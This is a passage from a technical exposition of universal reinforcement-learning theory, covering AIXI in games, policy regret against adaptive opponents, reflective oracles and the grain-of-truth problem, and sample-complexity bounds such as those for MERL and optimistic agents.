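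### Minimax with known rules

Hutter considers games like chess, in which two players with opposite goals take turns and nothing is left to chance. In round *k* the agent makes a move *a<sub>k</sub>* and the opponent replies with *o<sub>k</sub>*. After *n* rounds the final position has a score *V*, which is 1 if the agent has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 for a draw. The agent wants a high score and the opponent a low one. If both play perfectly, the agent's move is

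$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\min_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_n}\min_{o_n}V(a_1o_1\ldots a_no_n).$$

This is minimax. The agent picks the move with the best outcome, assuming that the opponent always finds the most damaging reply.

AIXI's formula takes averages where minimax takes minima, but the two can agree. A perfect opponent always makes the most damaging reply, so the true environment gives that reply a probability of 1 and every other reply a probability of 0. With all its weight on the lowest value, the average equals the minimum. Hutter proved that an informed agent, which knows both the rules and the opponent, therefore plays minimax if it looks at least one whole game ahead.

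The same formula does better than minimax against a weaker opponent. Suppose a safe move leads to a draw, while a risky one wins if the opponent errs and loses otherwise. Minimax always chooses the safe move. If the opponent errs 60 percent of the time, the risky move averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per game, so the informed agent plays it. Hutter expects AIXI to discover such weaknesses from past games.

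### One result per game

An agent that doesn't know the rules learns little from the score, which arrives only at the end of the game. In a single game, the score comes too late to help, so Hutter considers a long series of games.

He expects AIXI to begin with many illegal moves. If each of these immediately ends the game with a loss, AIXI quickly learns which moves are legal. It then learns to recognize lost positions, then the positions that lead to them, and so on. It tries to postpone defeat, and surviving 20, 30 or 40 moves against a chess master is already an achievement. At that stage AIXI might win a few games by luck, or guess from the symmetry of the rules that checkmating the opponent brings a reward. Once it knows all the rules, it plays minimax and beats every grandmaster.

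This account is plausible for chess, but it relies on more than the final scores. If a game ends immediately after an illegal move, AIXI can tell which move was wrong. Also, AIXI has a reason to postpone defeat only if a longer game delays the penalty. Hutter suggests padding short games with dummy moves so that all games have the same length. The penalty for losing on move 10 is then the same size as the penalty for losing on move 60 and arrives at the same time, so AIXI no longer has a reason to postpone defeat.

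A beginner learns very little from final scores. A player who wins one game in a hundred gets about 0.08 bits of information per game on average. Hutter proposes a teacher who grades every move and adjusts the standard so that about half the moves count as good. Each grade then carries close to one bit, so a 40-move game supplies up to 40 bits. The teacher could also show the agent good moves in sample positions, or start with simpler games. Hutter thinks that learning chess only from a reward for winning is probably too slow to be practical.

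Hutter (2012) reports in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an approximation of AIXI learned the simple games TicTacToe, Pacman and Kuhn Poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. These experiments show that such learning is possible, but they do not provide a performance bound that would extend to other games.

### Turning an environment into a game

A construction makes Hutter's comparison more precise. It is an illustration and does not come from his paper. Take any deterministic environment that lasts *m* steps, and define a game with these rules:

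1. The agent's moves are the actions available in the environment.
2. After each move, the opponent announces an observation and a reward.
3. If any announcement differs from what the environment would have returned, the agent scores 2 points at the end.
4. Otherwise the agent scores the average of the announced rewards, which lies between 0 and 1.

A perfect opponent minimizes the agent's score. A false announcement gives the agent 2 points and a true one at most 1, so the opponent always tells the truth. For the agent, playing this game is the same as acting in the environment, except that the score arrives at the end.

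The two-armed bandit becomes a game in which the agent names an arm and the opponent announces the payment. Over 1,000 rounds, always naming the left arm scores 0.6 and always naming the right scores 1. The opponent gains nothing by hiding the better arm, because it loses at least one point for a single lie.

The rules of the game consist of the environment's program, the number *m* and a short scoring rule, so the game is only slightly more complex than the environment. Conversely, a game against a fixed opponent is already an environment. A general bound for single games would therefore also cover all deterministic environments of finite length, and HeavenHell shows that no useful bound of this kind exists.

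A game needs dice to represent a random environment. Without them, a perfect opponent would always choose the worst result for the agent that the rules allow, instead of producing each result with its proper probability. This is a small extension, since games such as backgammon already combine dice with strategy.

The construction also separates the two kinds of difficulty. In the earlier game, the agent wins only by playing a secret sequence of 20 binary moves, which stays the same from game to game. An agent that knows the rules, including the sequence, wins every time without any search. An agent that does not know the sequence faces OnlyOne again, and needs about 524,000 games on average for its first win if all sequences are equally likely. At one game a minute, that is about a year of continuous play.

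None of the steps in Hutter's account of chess helps here, because every move is legal, every game lasts 20 moves, and no losing sequence is closer to winning than another. Unlimited computing power doesn't shorten the search either, because nothing the agent has seen contains the missing information.

### What a fresh start is worth

The comparison with general AI weakens when the agent plays many games. If every game has the same length and starting position, and the opponent carries nothing over between games, a blunder can lose the agent only that game. In repeated HeavenHell, the agent may lose the first game, but it then knows which action to take and wins all the others, so its regret is at most one game, however many it plays.

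Hutter calls such environments factorizable, because the probability of a series of games is the product of the probabilities of the individual games. He regards this as a strong form of separability, his general term for conditions that limit how much early actions affect later rewards. He therefore expected that one could prove good reward bounds for AIXI in games, and that no agent without extra information would learn a game faster than AIXI.

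A finite bound is easy to find for a specially designed agent. If the agent has *A* possible moves in each of *n* rounds and the opponent is deterministic, there are *A<sup>n</sup>* move sequences, and each always leads to the same result. An agent can try every sequence once and then repeat the best, as in OnlyOne, so it plays at most *A<sup>n</sup>* suboptimal games.

For 20 binary moves, this limit is about a million games, and the secret sequence shows that no agent can do much better in the worst case. With 30 possible moves in each of 40 rounds, the limit is about 10<sup>59</sup>. Starting each game afresh removes the linear regret that traps cause, but the search can still take exponentially many games. A useful bound also requires that losing a game reveal something about how to win.

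AIXI has a further handicap because it starts without the information that the games are independent. Its mixture includes environments in which losing one game ruins all later ones. Under a dogmatic prior, it could keep repeating an opening that always draws to avoid such a penalty, even if another opening would win and trying it would be harmless. Hutter's expectation of good bounds therefore needs an assumption about the prior as well as the game.

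### Opponents that remember

Real opponents often remember earlier games, which can reintroduce traps. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

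An opponent that plays tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. If the agent defects once at the start and cooperates from then on, it gets 4 points, then 0, then 3 in every later round. After 1,000 rounds it has 2,998, only two fewer than if it had always cooperated.

A grim opponent cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. Against this opponent, the same first move leaves the agent with at most 1 point in each later round, for a total of at most 1,003 instead of 3,000. Another opponent might permanently punish the first act of cooperation. An agent that doesn't know which of the two it faces has the same problem as in HeavenHell, because it cannot undo its first move.

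Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proved the general result in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. In their setting, the player chooses an action in each round and sees only the loss from that action, which lies between 0 and 1. The opponent can make that loss depend on everything the player has done so far. The policy regret is the player's total loss minus what it would have lost by playing the best single action from the start.

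Their proof is similar to HeavenHell. The opponent assigns no loss in the first round. In every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 if the player's first action was the one its algorithm was more likely to choose, and no loss otherwise. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory.

The usual definition of regret misses this loss because it measures how much less the player would have lost by changing its action in each round if the opponent had still reacted to the original actions. In the proof, the loss in each round after the first doesn't depend on the action taken in that round, so the usual regret is zero. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm could even lower this kind of regret by provoking the opponent into punishing every action equally, because the alternatives would then look just as bad.

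In the prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, the two measures favour opposite behaviour:

| Agent's play over 1,000 rounds | Total reward | Usual regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1,003 | 0 | 1,997 |

In any single round, defecting gains one point if the opponent's move stays the same, so the usual regret penalizes the cooperative agent even though it earns three times as much. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that this conflict is general. Against some opponents, every sequence of actions that keeps one kind of regret sublinear makes the other grow linearly.

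A limit on the opponent's memory makes useful bounds possible. Suppose the loss depends only on the current action and the previous *m*. Arora and colleagues let an ordinary bandit algorithm choose an action and repeat it for a block of τ rounds. Only the first *m* rounds of a block still reflect earlier choices, and the rest show what the action is worth when the player sticks to it. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most *R*(*J*) over *J* rounds, the policy regret over *T* rounds is at most

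$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau .$$

Longer blocks reduce the middle term, which comes from the opponent's memory, but they give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. If the original algorithm's regret is of order √*J*, the best block length gives a policy regret of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. For two actions, a million rounds and an opponent that remembers one round, the bound is about 43,000. If the opponent remembers ten rounds and the player does not know this, the bound rises to about 235,000.

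These figures compare the player only with the best single action. Many games require a sequence of actions, and an opponent that remembers 20 moves could reward only a secret combination of them. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) compares the player with the best sequence of actions, which is a stricter measure. It notes that limiting the opponent's memory is then not enough to make efficient learning possible, and studies more specific restrictions on the opponent.

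### Two learners in repeated games

Poland and Hutter tested how universal learners cope with opponents that react. They replaced the class of all programs with a small class to make the calculations feasible. The tests used five two-player games with two actions per player.

One learner was a small version of AIXI. It assumed that the opponent's next move depended only on the last round, started with a uniform prior over such opponents and planned eight rounds ahead. While it was still learning the payoffs, it treated a reward of 16 as possible, four times the highest reward in any of the games. Without this optimism, it would often have had to plan much further ahead before it explored.

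In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent soon learned to defect against an opponent that moved at random and to cooperate with tit for tat. It also learned to cooperate with an opponent that required two cooperative moves in a row, but not with one that required three. The agent assigned a low probability to three unrewarded moves leading to cooperation, so the expected gain within its horizon was too small to make up for the reward lost on those moves. Poland and Hutter explain that the necessary planning effort grows exponentially with the length of the sequence the agent has to try.

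The horizon also affected learning in the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation earns the highest reward, but only if both players choose it. When the agent planned nine rounds ahead, it learned to cooperate with the opponent that required two cooperative moves, but when it planned eight, it did not. Two identical copies of the agent playing each other in the prisoner's dilemma made the same move in every round and did not learn correctly.

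The second learner, Follow or Explore, has a performance guarantee. It chooses among a set of strategies called experts and follows one for a block of rounds before choosing again. Some of its choices are random, to make sure that it keeps testing all the experts, and the blocks get longer so that it can see delayed effects. With *n* equally weighted experts, its average loss after *T* rounds exceeds that of the best expert by at most about

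$$n^2\,T^{-1/10},$$

up to a constant factor. This rate is very slow, since halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many rounds. With unequal prior weights, the excess also includes a term proportional to *w*<sup>−22</sup>/*T*, where *w* is the weight of the best expert. If that expert has a complexity of 20 bits, the term stays above 1 until about round 10<sup>132</sup>. Poland and Hutter mention that faster rates are possible, at the price of a power of 1/*w* that rises as the rate improves.

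In the experiments it learned much more slowly than the small AIXI, a Bayesian agent. But because it explored constantly, it learned to cooperate with the opponent that required three cooperative moves, which the small AIXI failed to do by planning.

The guarantee holds even against opponents that punish a mistake forever, but only because of how it measures the best expert. Poland and Hutter consider an opponent that gives the player no loss as long as the player keeps repeating its first action, and a loss of 1 in every round after the first change. A learner that tries both actions therefore loses 1 in every later round. For this reason, Poland and Hutter compare the learner with an expert that takes over in the learner's current situation, where the expert would do just as badly. Like Hutter's count of wrong decisions, this comparison ignores the loss that the learner has already made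 unavoidable.

### An opponent that simulates the agent

An opponent that can calculate what an agent will do can also keep the agent's reward at zero without setting a trap. Leike and Hutter construct such an environment for any computable, deterministic policy. The environment runs a copy of the policy and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does. If the agent ever acts differently, every reward after that is 1.

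The agent never differs from its copy, so it never gets a reward. Its regret after *m* steps is *m*, because any other first action would have earned the maximum. The environment's program is only slightly longer than the agent's. Unlike in HeavenHell, the agent could still escape at every step by choosing a different action. Every decision it makes is therefore wrong, so it also fails Hutter's test of counting wrong decisions. No computable, deterministic agent can be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

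Randomizing its actions only halves the agent's loss. In a variant with two actions, the environment calculates how likely the agent is to choose each action at each step and rewards the less likely one. The environment cannot predict the agent's coin tosses, but the agent still wins at most about half the time, while a player who knew the environment would win every time.

This construction does not work against AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable and no ordinary program can run a copy of it. Leike and Hutter use the construction to prove that AIXI is incomputable. Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. The environment built from that program would be in AIXI's mixture with some weight *w*, and its weight would never fall below *w* because it would predict every reward of 0 correctly. Deviating from the program's actions would always be worth at least *w*, since in this environment it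 brings a reward of 1 forever. But AIXI's estimate of the value of following the program would approach the true value, 0. Once that estimate fell below *w*, AIXI would deviate, contradicting the assumption that the program computes its actions.

### Agents that model each other

AIXI's guarantees cover an opponent that runs on an ordinary computer, but not an opponent like itself. Its mixture contains only computable environments, and an environment that includes another AIXI is not computable. Even the proof that AIXI predicts its percepts well no longer applies, because it requires the true environment to have weight 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> in the mixture.

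Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know the payoffs of a repeated game but not each other's strategies. If each player gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability and plays Bayes-optimally, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small ε by changing strategy alone. The theorem does not bound the number of rounds this takes.

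*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows how easily a class of strategies can fail to contain a player's best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, one class consists of all strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the class. If tit for tat is added, the best response may lie outside the class.

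Their solution gives all players access to a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. One can ask the oracle whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, even if that program consults the oracle itself. Such questions can lead to a paradox, because a program could ask which of its two outputs is more likely and then produce the other one. Any definite answer would be false, but the oracle can choose its answer by tossing a fair coin. The program then produces each output half the time, and neither is more likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this randomization as how the oracle avoids contradiction.

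Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to build a class that contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for beliefs about the class. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means an ordinary program can get closer and closer to their answers, but we never know how close it is.

A grain of truth does not protect an agent from a bad prior. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues give both players dogmatic priors and don't tell them the rules. The first player shows heads, heads, tails over and over, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, which is enough to keep both from trying anything else. Each could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but neither does, so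 they never reach an equilibrium.

If the players don't know the game, the convergence theorem therefore requires agents that explore more than Bayes-optimal agents do. Leike and colleagues prove the theorem for Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts optimally for that environment over one effective horizon. The probability that each player is within ε of its best response then approaches one, but the theorem again gives no rate of convergence.

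*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completed the solution for players who do know the game. The 2016 paper had suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied, but did not define the right class of strategies or give a proof. The new proof does not require forced exploration, and the players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies with strong discounting, the players end up playing close to an even mix of heads and tails, although a Bayes-optimal player never has to randomize.

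Earlier theorems seemed to rule out such a result. John Nachbar showed that several natural requirements on a class of strategies conflict with one another. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the conflict because their class contains random strategies that no deterministic strategy in the class can imitate, even roughly. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that learning fails if one adds small random real numbers to the payoffs, because exact ties then almost never occur, so rational players have no reason to randomize. The new theorem does not allow such arbitrary changes, and the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs to make the ties exact.

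The solution assumes that all players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

An agent that predicts its own behaviour avoids some of this difficulty, since it can use one oracle for both itself and its environment. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI from 2023, chooses its next action by predicting what it will do afterwards, instead of planning every later step. Its convergence argument assumed that the agent's own policy was among those it considered possible, but nobody had constructed a class of policies that met this assumption. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using reflective oracles. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does the same with both these oracles and a variant called a reflective universal inductor, within a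 framework in which agents treat themselves as part of the world they predict.

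## Bounds for finite and compact classes, and why they fail for all computable environments

An agent that knows its environment is one of *N* candidates can have a finite bound on its sample complexity, whatever the candidates are. Sample complexity is the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than ε below optimal. The bound cannot limit regret, because the two environments in HeavenHell are enough to cause linear regret. It grows in proportion to *N*, so it is large even for a class of fairly simple environments. No finite bound exists for the class of all computable environments.

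### Optimistic agents

The easiest case is a finite class of *N* deterministic environments that includes the true one. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that picks the environment whose optimal policy has the highest value and follows that policy. When a percept contradicts that environment, the agent removes every environment that the history rules out and picks again from the rest in the same way.

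Suppose no percept ever contradicts the agent's current choice. The agent then receives exactly the reward it was promised. The true environment is still on the list and promises no more than that, so the agent is acting optimally even if it has the wrong environment in mind. It can therefore be far from optimal only when a contradiction is about to occur within its effective horizon. At most *N* − 1 contradictions can occur, so the number of steps with a gap above ε is at most

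$$(N-1)\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)} .$$

Sunehag and Hutter do not divide values by the total discount weight, and neither do the other sample-complexity results below. With γ = 0.9, values then lie between 0 and 10, so ε = 0.1 is one percent of the range. With these settings, the bound is 414 steps for 10 environments and about 48 million steps for 2<sup>20</sup> environments.

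In the two-armed bandit, the optimistic agent pulls the right arm first because that arm might give a reward of 1. If it gives no reward, the agent loses 0.6 and always pulls the left arm after that. The Bayes-optimal agent that assigns a 10 percent probability to the right arm giving a reward never tries it, so a Bayesian agent can fail permanently even in a class of two deterministic environments.

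A single percept rarely rules out a noisy environment, so Sunehag and Hutter remove a candidate when the probability it assigned to the history falls below a fixed fraction *z* of the highest probability that any candidate assigned to it. With 10 candidates and *z* = 0.005, the agent keeps the true environment with a probability of at least 95.5 percent, and in that case it eventually comes within any ε of the optimal value. They did not bound how long this takes.

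### How MERL works

A year later, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, proved a finite bound for noisy environments. Their algorithm is called MERL, for Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning. The *N* candidates, or models, may depend on the whole history and may contain traps. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, MERL is within ε of optimal except on a number of steps of order

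$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\,\varepsilon(1-\gamma)} ,$$

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Work out the optimal policy for each surviving model. Among these policies, find the one whose value two surviving models disagree about most.
2. If the two values differ by more than ε/4, follow that policy for one effective horizon and compare the discounted reward actually received with the two predictions.
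3. Otherwise, take one action from the optimal policy for the first surviving model on the list.
4. Discard a model when its predictions have missed by more than chance can plausibly explain.

The horizon in step 2 is long enough that later rewards add at most ε/8 to any value. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is 67 steps.

Exploration makes progress because the two chosen models make the highest and lowest predictions. As long as the true model has not been eliminated, its prediction lies between theirs. Their predictions differ by more than ε/4, so at least one must be wrong by more than ε/8. MERL counts an error as positive if the higher prediction was too high or the lower one too low. A false model's errors are therefore never negative on average, so they do not cancel out over time, while the true model's errors average zero.

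After *E* explorations in which a model was one of the extremes, MERL discards it if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{E}x_i\;\ge\;\sqrt{2E\ln\frac{E}{\delta_1}} ,$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th miss as a fraction of the largest possible return, and δ<sub>1</sub> is a small number calculated mainly from δ and *N*. Chance errors add up to something of order √*E*, but a persistent error adds up in proportion to *E* and eventually exceeds the limit.

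Algorithms for Markov decision processes usually test models in more detail, by counting how often each state follows each action and discarding models that disagree with these frequencies. In a general environment, no history ever repeats, so every count would stay at zero or one. Testing predicted returns avoids this problem because every model predicts a return from every history, so the agent can add up a model's errors across different histories.

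In the bandit, the two models' predictions differ most for the policy of always pulling the right arm, where they are 10 and 0. MERL tests this policy for 67 steps at a time. For δ = 0.05, it discards the wrong model after 28 tests, or about 1,900 steps. If the right arm gives no reward, MERL loses about 1,100 units of reward during these tests, while the optimistic agent loses 0.6. A single pull would be enough to identify the wrong model because both models are deterministic, but MERL does not use this fact.

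When MERL is not exploring, all surviving models assign nearly the same value to each model's optimal policy, so following any one of these policies is within 5ε/8 of optimal in the true environment. The proof must also cover the times when MERL is about to explore, because its value is low then too. Lattimore and colleagues show that these times are limited, because exploration soon happens if it is likely within the next horizon, and the number of explorations is bounded.

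The hardest part of the proof is bounding the number of explorations. The agent sees that one of two models was wrong but not which one, so it may test a model many times when the other was wrong. These tests raise *E*, and with it the total miss needed for removal, without adding evidence. The proof shows that some false model must still be wrong often enough to be discarded before the total number of explorations exceeds the bound.

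### The size of the bound

For *N* = 10, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the leading term *N*/(ε²(1 − γ)³) is one million steps. The full bound that Lattimore and colleagues proved, including constants and logarithms, is nearly four billion times larger. A constant of 2<sup>16</sup> contributes a factor of about 65,000, and the squared logarithm contributes a further factor of 890. The rest comes from the length of the horizon and from sorting explorations by the size of the disagreement. The table uses δ = 0.05.

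| Number of environments | Optimistic agent, no noise | MERL, leading term | MERL, proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 414 | 10<sup>6</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 2<sup>20</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 2<sup>100</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 10<sup>35</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>46</sup> |

At a million steps per second, an agent would need more than a century to take 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> steps. Hutter had in mind an agent that lives for about four billion steps, so the proved bound guarantees nothing about its performance, even with only ten candidates.

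Part of the excess probably comes from the proof, but the algorithm is also slow. If ε = 0.1, a false model may be off by as little as 0.00125 of the largest return per test. MERL's rule for discarding models then needs about 38 million tests, or 2.5 billion steps, to remove one such model from a list of ten. The leading term is most useful for showing how the bound scales. Halving ε quadruples the term, and doubling the number of candidates doubles it.

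Lattimore and colleagues also show that the scaling cannot be improved in general. In their hardest class, the agent faces the same choice among *N* actions in every environment, and the environments differ only in which action is slightly better than the rest. This is a noisy version of OnlyOne. Known results for bandits imply that every algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log\frac1\delta$$

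steps on this class, which matches MERL's bound apart from logarithmic factors.

A natural finite class for a universal agent consists of all environments with programs of at most *K* bits. There are up to about 2<sup>*K*</sup> of them, so MERL's bound is finite but exponential in *K*. Each extra ten bits makes it more than a thousand times larger. No agent can avoid this exponential growth, because the class includes OnlyOne environments with nearly 2<sup>*K*</sup> possible correct actions. By contrast, the bound for Solomonoff's predictor grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

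### Traps and what the bound ignores

MERL's bound holds even in classes with traps because, like Hutter's count of wrong decisions, it compares the agent with the best policy from the history the agent has reached. If MERL enters the hell state in the HeavenHell environment, that counts as only one bad step.

The bound therefore gives little information about how much reward MERL collects in such a class. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that in some classes the algorithm with the lowest sample complexity would head straight for a trap. MERL does not, so its bound in those classes is worse. They consider this a failure of the sample-complexity criterion.

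Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that the agent first rule out every action that leads to disaster in at least one candidate environment, then choose optimistically among the rest. The error bound would still hold, but only relative to the remaining actions, which may not include the best one. In HeavenHell this method rules out both actions, so the agent has to reconsider them.

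They also criticize how MERL explores. MERL tests whatever its models disagree about most, even if the result cannot affect what it should do. Suppose one option is certain to give 0.9 and another gives somewhere between 0 and 0.3. MERL may test the second option to find out how bad it is, whereas an optimistic agent ignores it because even 0.3 is less than 0.9.

Sunehag and Hutter therefore combined MERL's rule for discarding models with optimistic choice. They proved a bound of order *N*/ε², up to logarithms, for this combination, but only when the agent maximizes only the next reward. They conjecture that it matches MERL's bound for longer horizons too, and expect this to be even harder to prove than the original result.

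### Compact classes

MERL also works for some infinite classes, if a finite number of environments can stand in for all the others. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value that any policy can have in them, from any history:

$$d(\nu_1,\nu_2)=\sup_{h,\pi}\left|V^{\pi}_{\nu_1}(h)-V^{\pi}_{\nu_2}(h)\right| .$$

A ball of radius ε contains every environment within distance ε of its centre. A cover is a set of balls that together contain the whole class. A compact class has a finite cover by balls of radius ε for every ε > 0.

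For example, a bandit might have one familiar arm and one new arm that pays 1 with an unknown probability *p* and 0 otherwise. There are infinitely many possible values of *p*, but with γ = 0.9, changing *p* by 0.001 changes the value of any policy by at most 0.1. Every *p* is within 0.001 of one of the 500 values 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, …, 0.999, so these values give a complete cover for ε = 0.1.

A modified version of MERL keeps its records for whole balls of environments. It counts a miss only to the extent that every environment in the ball would have missed, and when a ball fails the test, it discards every environment in that ball. MERL's bound then holds with *N* as the number of balls, but the agent is now guaranteed to come within 2ε of optimal. For the bandit with one new arm, the leading term is 50 million steps.

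The number of balls in a cover grows quickly with the number of unknown quantities. The same method needs 500<sup>2</sup> balls for two new arms and 500<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>27</sup>, for ten. Ordinary bandit algorithms need a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of arms, because each pull gives information about that arm in every environment at once. MERL's bound must also hold for classes without this shared structure.

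### Options that unlock later

The class of all computable environments is not compact, and a small part of it is enough to rule out a finite bound. In the example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. In environment ν<sub>*k*</sub>, a second action gives 0 before step *k* and 1 from then on, while in ν<sub>∞</sub> it always gives 0. All of these environments are computable, and none has a trap, since the agent can switch actions at any time.

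These environments have no finite cover. Any two that unlock at different steps give different rewards for the second action on at least one step, so some policy has values in them that differ by at least 1. A ball of radius 0.1 cannot contain both, so covering infinitely many such environments would take infinitely many balls.

Suppose that a deterministic agent makes at most *C* errors in each of these environments, where an error is a step with a value more than 0.1 below optimal. In ν<sub>∞</sub>, each test of the second action loses 0.5 and is therefore an error. The agent can test at most *C* times, so after some step *T* it never tests again.

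In the environment that unlocks at step *T* + 1, the same agent receives the same percepts as before up to step *T*, so it takes the same actions. After that, it never discovers the better option, like AIXI once it stops exploring. Every later step is an error, which contradicts the assumption.

Random exploration does not help. A sample-complexity bound must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. With that probability the agent eventually stops testing in ν<sub>∞</sub>, and one can choose an unlocking step late enough that the agent is very unlikely to test after it. For any δ below one half, the agent then makes infinitely many errors with probability greater than δ, and the bound fails.

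The argument assumes only that the number of errors in each environment has some finite limit *C*, which can differ between environments. It therefore also excludes bounds that depend on *K*(μ), including exponential ones. In this respect the result is stronger than the one from OnlyOne, which still allows a bound of about 2<sup>*K*</sup>.

Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* contains the main idea of this argument. It uses environments in which the better reward unlocks only after the agent has chosen the second action many times in a row. The repetition is necessary because the result also covers discounts with a growing horizon, for which a single test loses the agent almost no discounted reward.

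A finite bound is possible again if the agent knows that the second action unlocks within the first *n* steps or never. If the agent tests at most *C* times in ν<sub>∞</sub>, some stretch of about *n*/*C* steps has no test. The unlocking could come at the start of that stretch, and the agent would then make about *n*/*C* errors. Since this number must also be at most *C*, *C* must be at least about √*n*.

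For *n* = 1 million, this is at least about 1,000 errors. An agent that tests every 4,000 steps makes about 8,000 errors, half during its tests and half while waiting for the first test after the unlocking. The class contains about a million environments, so the leading term of MERL's bound is about 10<sup>11</sup> steps. Making the deadline 100 times later makes the minimum number of errors 10 times larger, and without a deadline no finite bound on errors is possible.

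### Adding environments one at a time

An agent can still work with an infinite list of environments if it considers only part of it at a time. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) let their optimistic agent start with a few deterministic environments and gradually add more. A budget that grows with time limits how many contradictions the agent may run into. The agent adds the next environment only while it is below budget, so that it settles existing disagreements before creating new ones.

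By step *t*, an agent that maximizes only the next reward has made at most as many errors as the budget allows, plus a constant equal to the number of steps before the true environment joins the list. If the budget is √*t*, it allows about 1,000 errors in the first million steps, and the proportion of errors goes to zero as *t* grows.

The main weakness is the constant, which can be very large. In the version with the strictest limit, the agent can have added at most √*t* environments by step *t*. If the true environment is number 2<sup>20</sup> on the list, the agent cannot consider it until about step 2<sup>40</sup>, or one trillion. A faster-growing limit would let the agent add it sooner but allow more errors afterwards. The agent cannot tell when the true environment has been added, so it has to keep adding others.

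This does not conflict with the argument about late unlocking, because the budget grows without limit, so the total number of errors may too.

### Laws and Markov decision processes

Bounds become much smaller when one observation can rule out many environments at once. Sunehag and Hutter describe such classes using laws, where each law predicts some features of the next percept and makes no prediction about the others. A set of laws defines an environment if the laws cover every feature and never contradict each other.

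In one example, a percept has *m* features, each either always 0 or always 1. There are 2<sup>*m*</sup> such environments but only 2*m* laws, two for each feature. When a percept contradicts a law, the agent discards every environment that uses it. The optimistic agent's bound therefore depends on the number of laws rather than the number of environments. With 20 features, this lowers the bound from about 48 million steps to about 920.

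Markov decision processes have the same advantage. If the agent learns that a certain action in state 1 leads to state 2, it can discard every process in which that action leads somewhere else. With 10 states and 2 actions, the transitions can be arranged in 10<sup>20</sup> deterministic ways, so MERL's leading term would be at least 10<sup>25</sup> steps. Lattimore and colleagues point out that applying their bound directly gives an exponential dependence on the number of states, when the true dependence is at most quadratic.

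Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved how many samples are needed when the agent has a simulator that can show the result of any action in any state. The number is of order

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\log\frac N\delta ,$$

and no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. The formula looks like MERL's, but *N* here is the number of combinations of a state and an action. For 10 states and 2 actions, *N* is 20. With the same ε, γ and δ as before, the leading term is two million samples, and the full bound with its constants is about 1.2 billion. The simulator removes the problem of reaching a state before learning about it, so these figures are not directly comparable with an agent's lifetime.

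For an agent without a simulator, theorists usually bound regret. Jaksch and colleagues proved a lower bound of about √(*DSAT*), where *D* is the diameter, *S* the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *T* the number of steps. The upper bound they proved for their algorithm is larger by a factor of about √(*DS*).

*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) closed the gap with an algorithm that has the best possible worst-case regret and is practical to compute. Its regret is of order √(*HSAT*), where *H* is the span, roughly the most extra reward that an optimal agent can gain in the long run from starting in a better state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is at most the diameter *D*, because an agent in a worse state can reach the better one in about *D* steps and loses at most one unit of reward on each. The algorithm does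 not need the span as an input.

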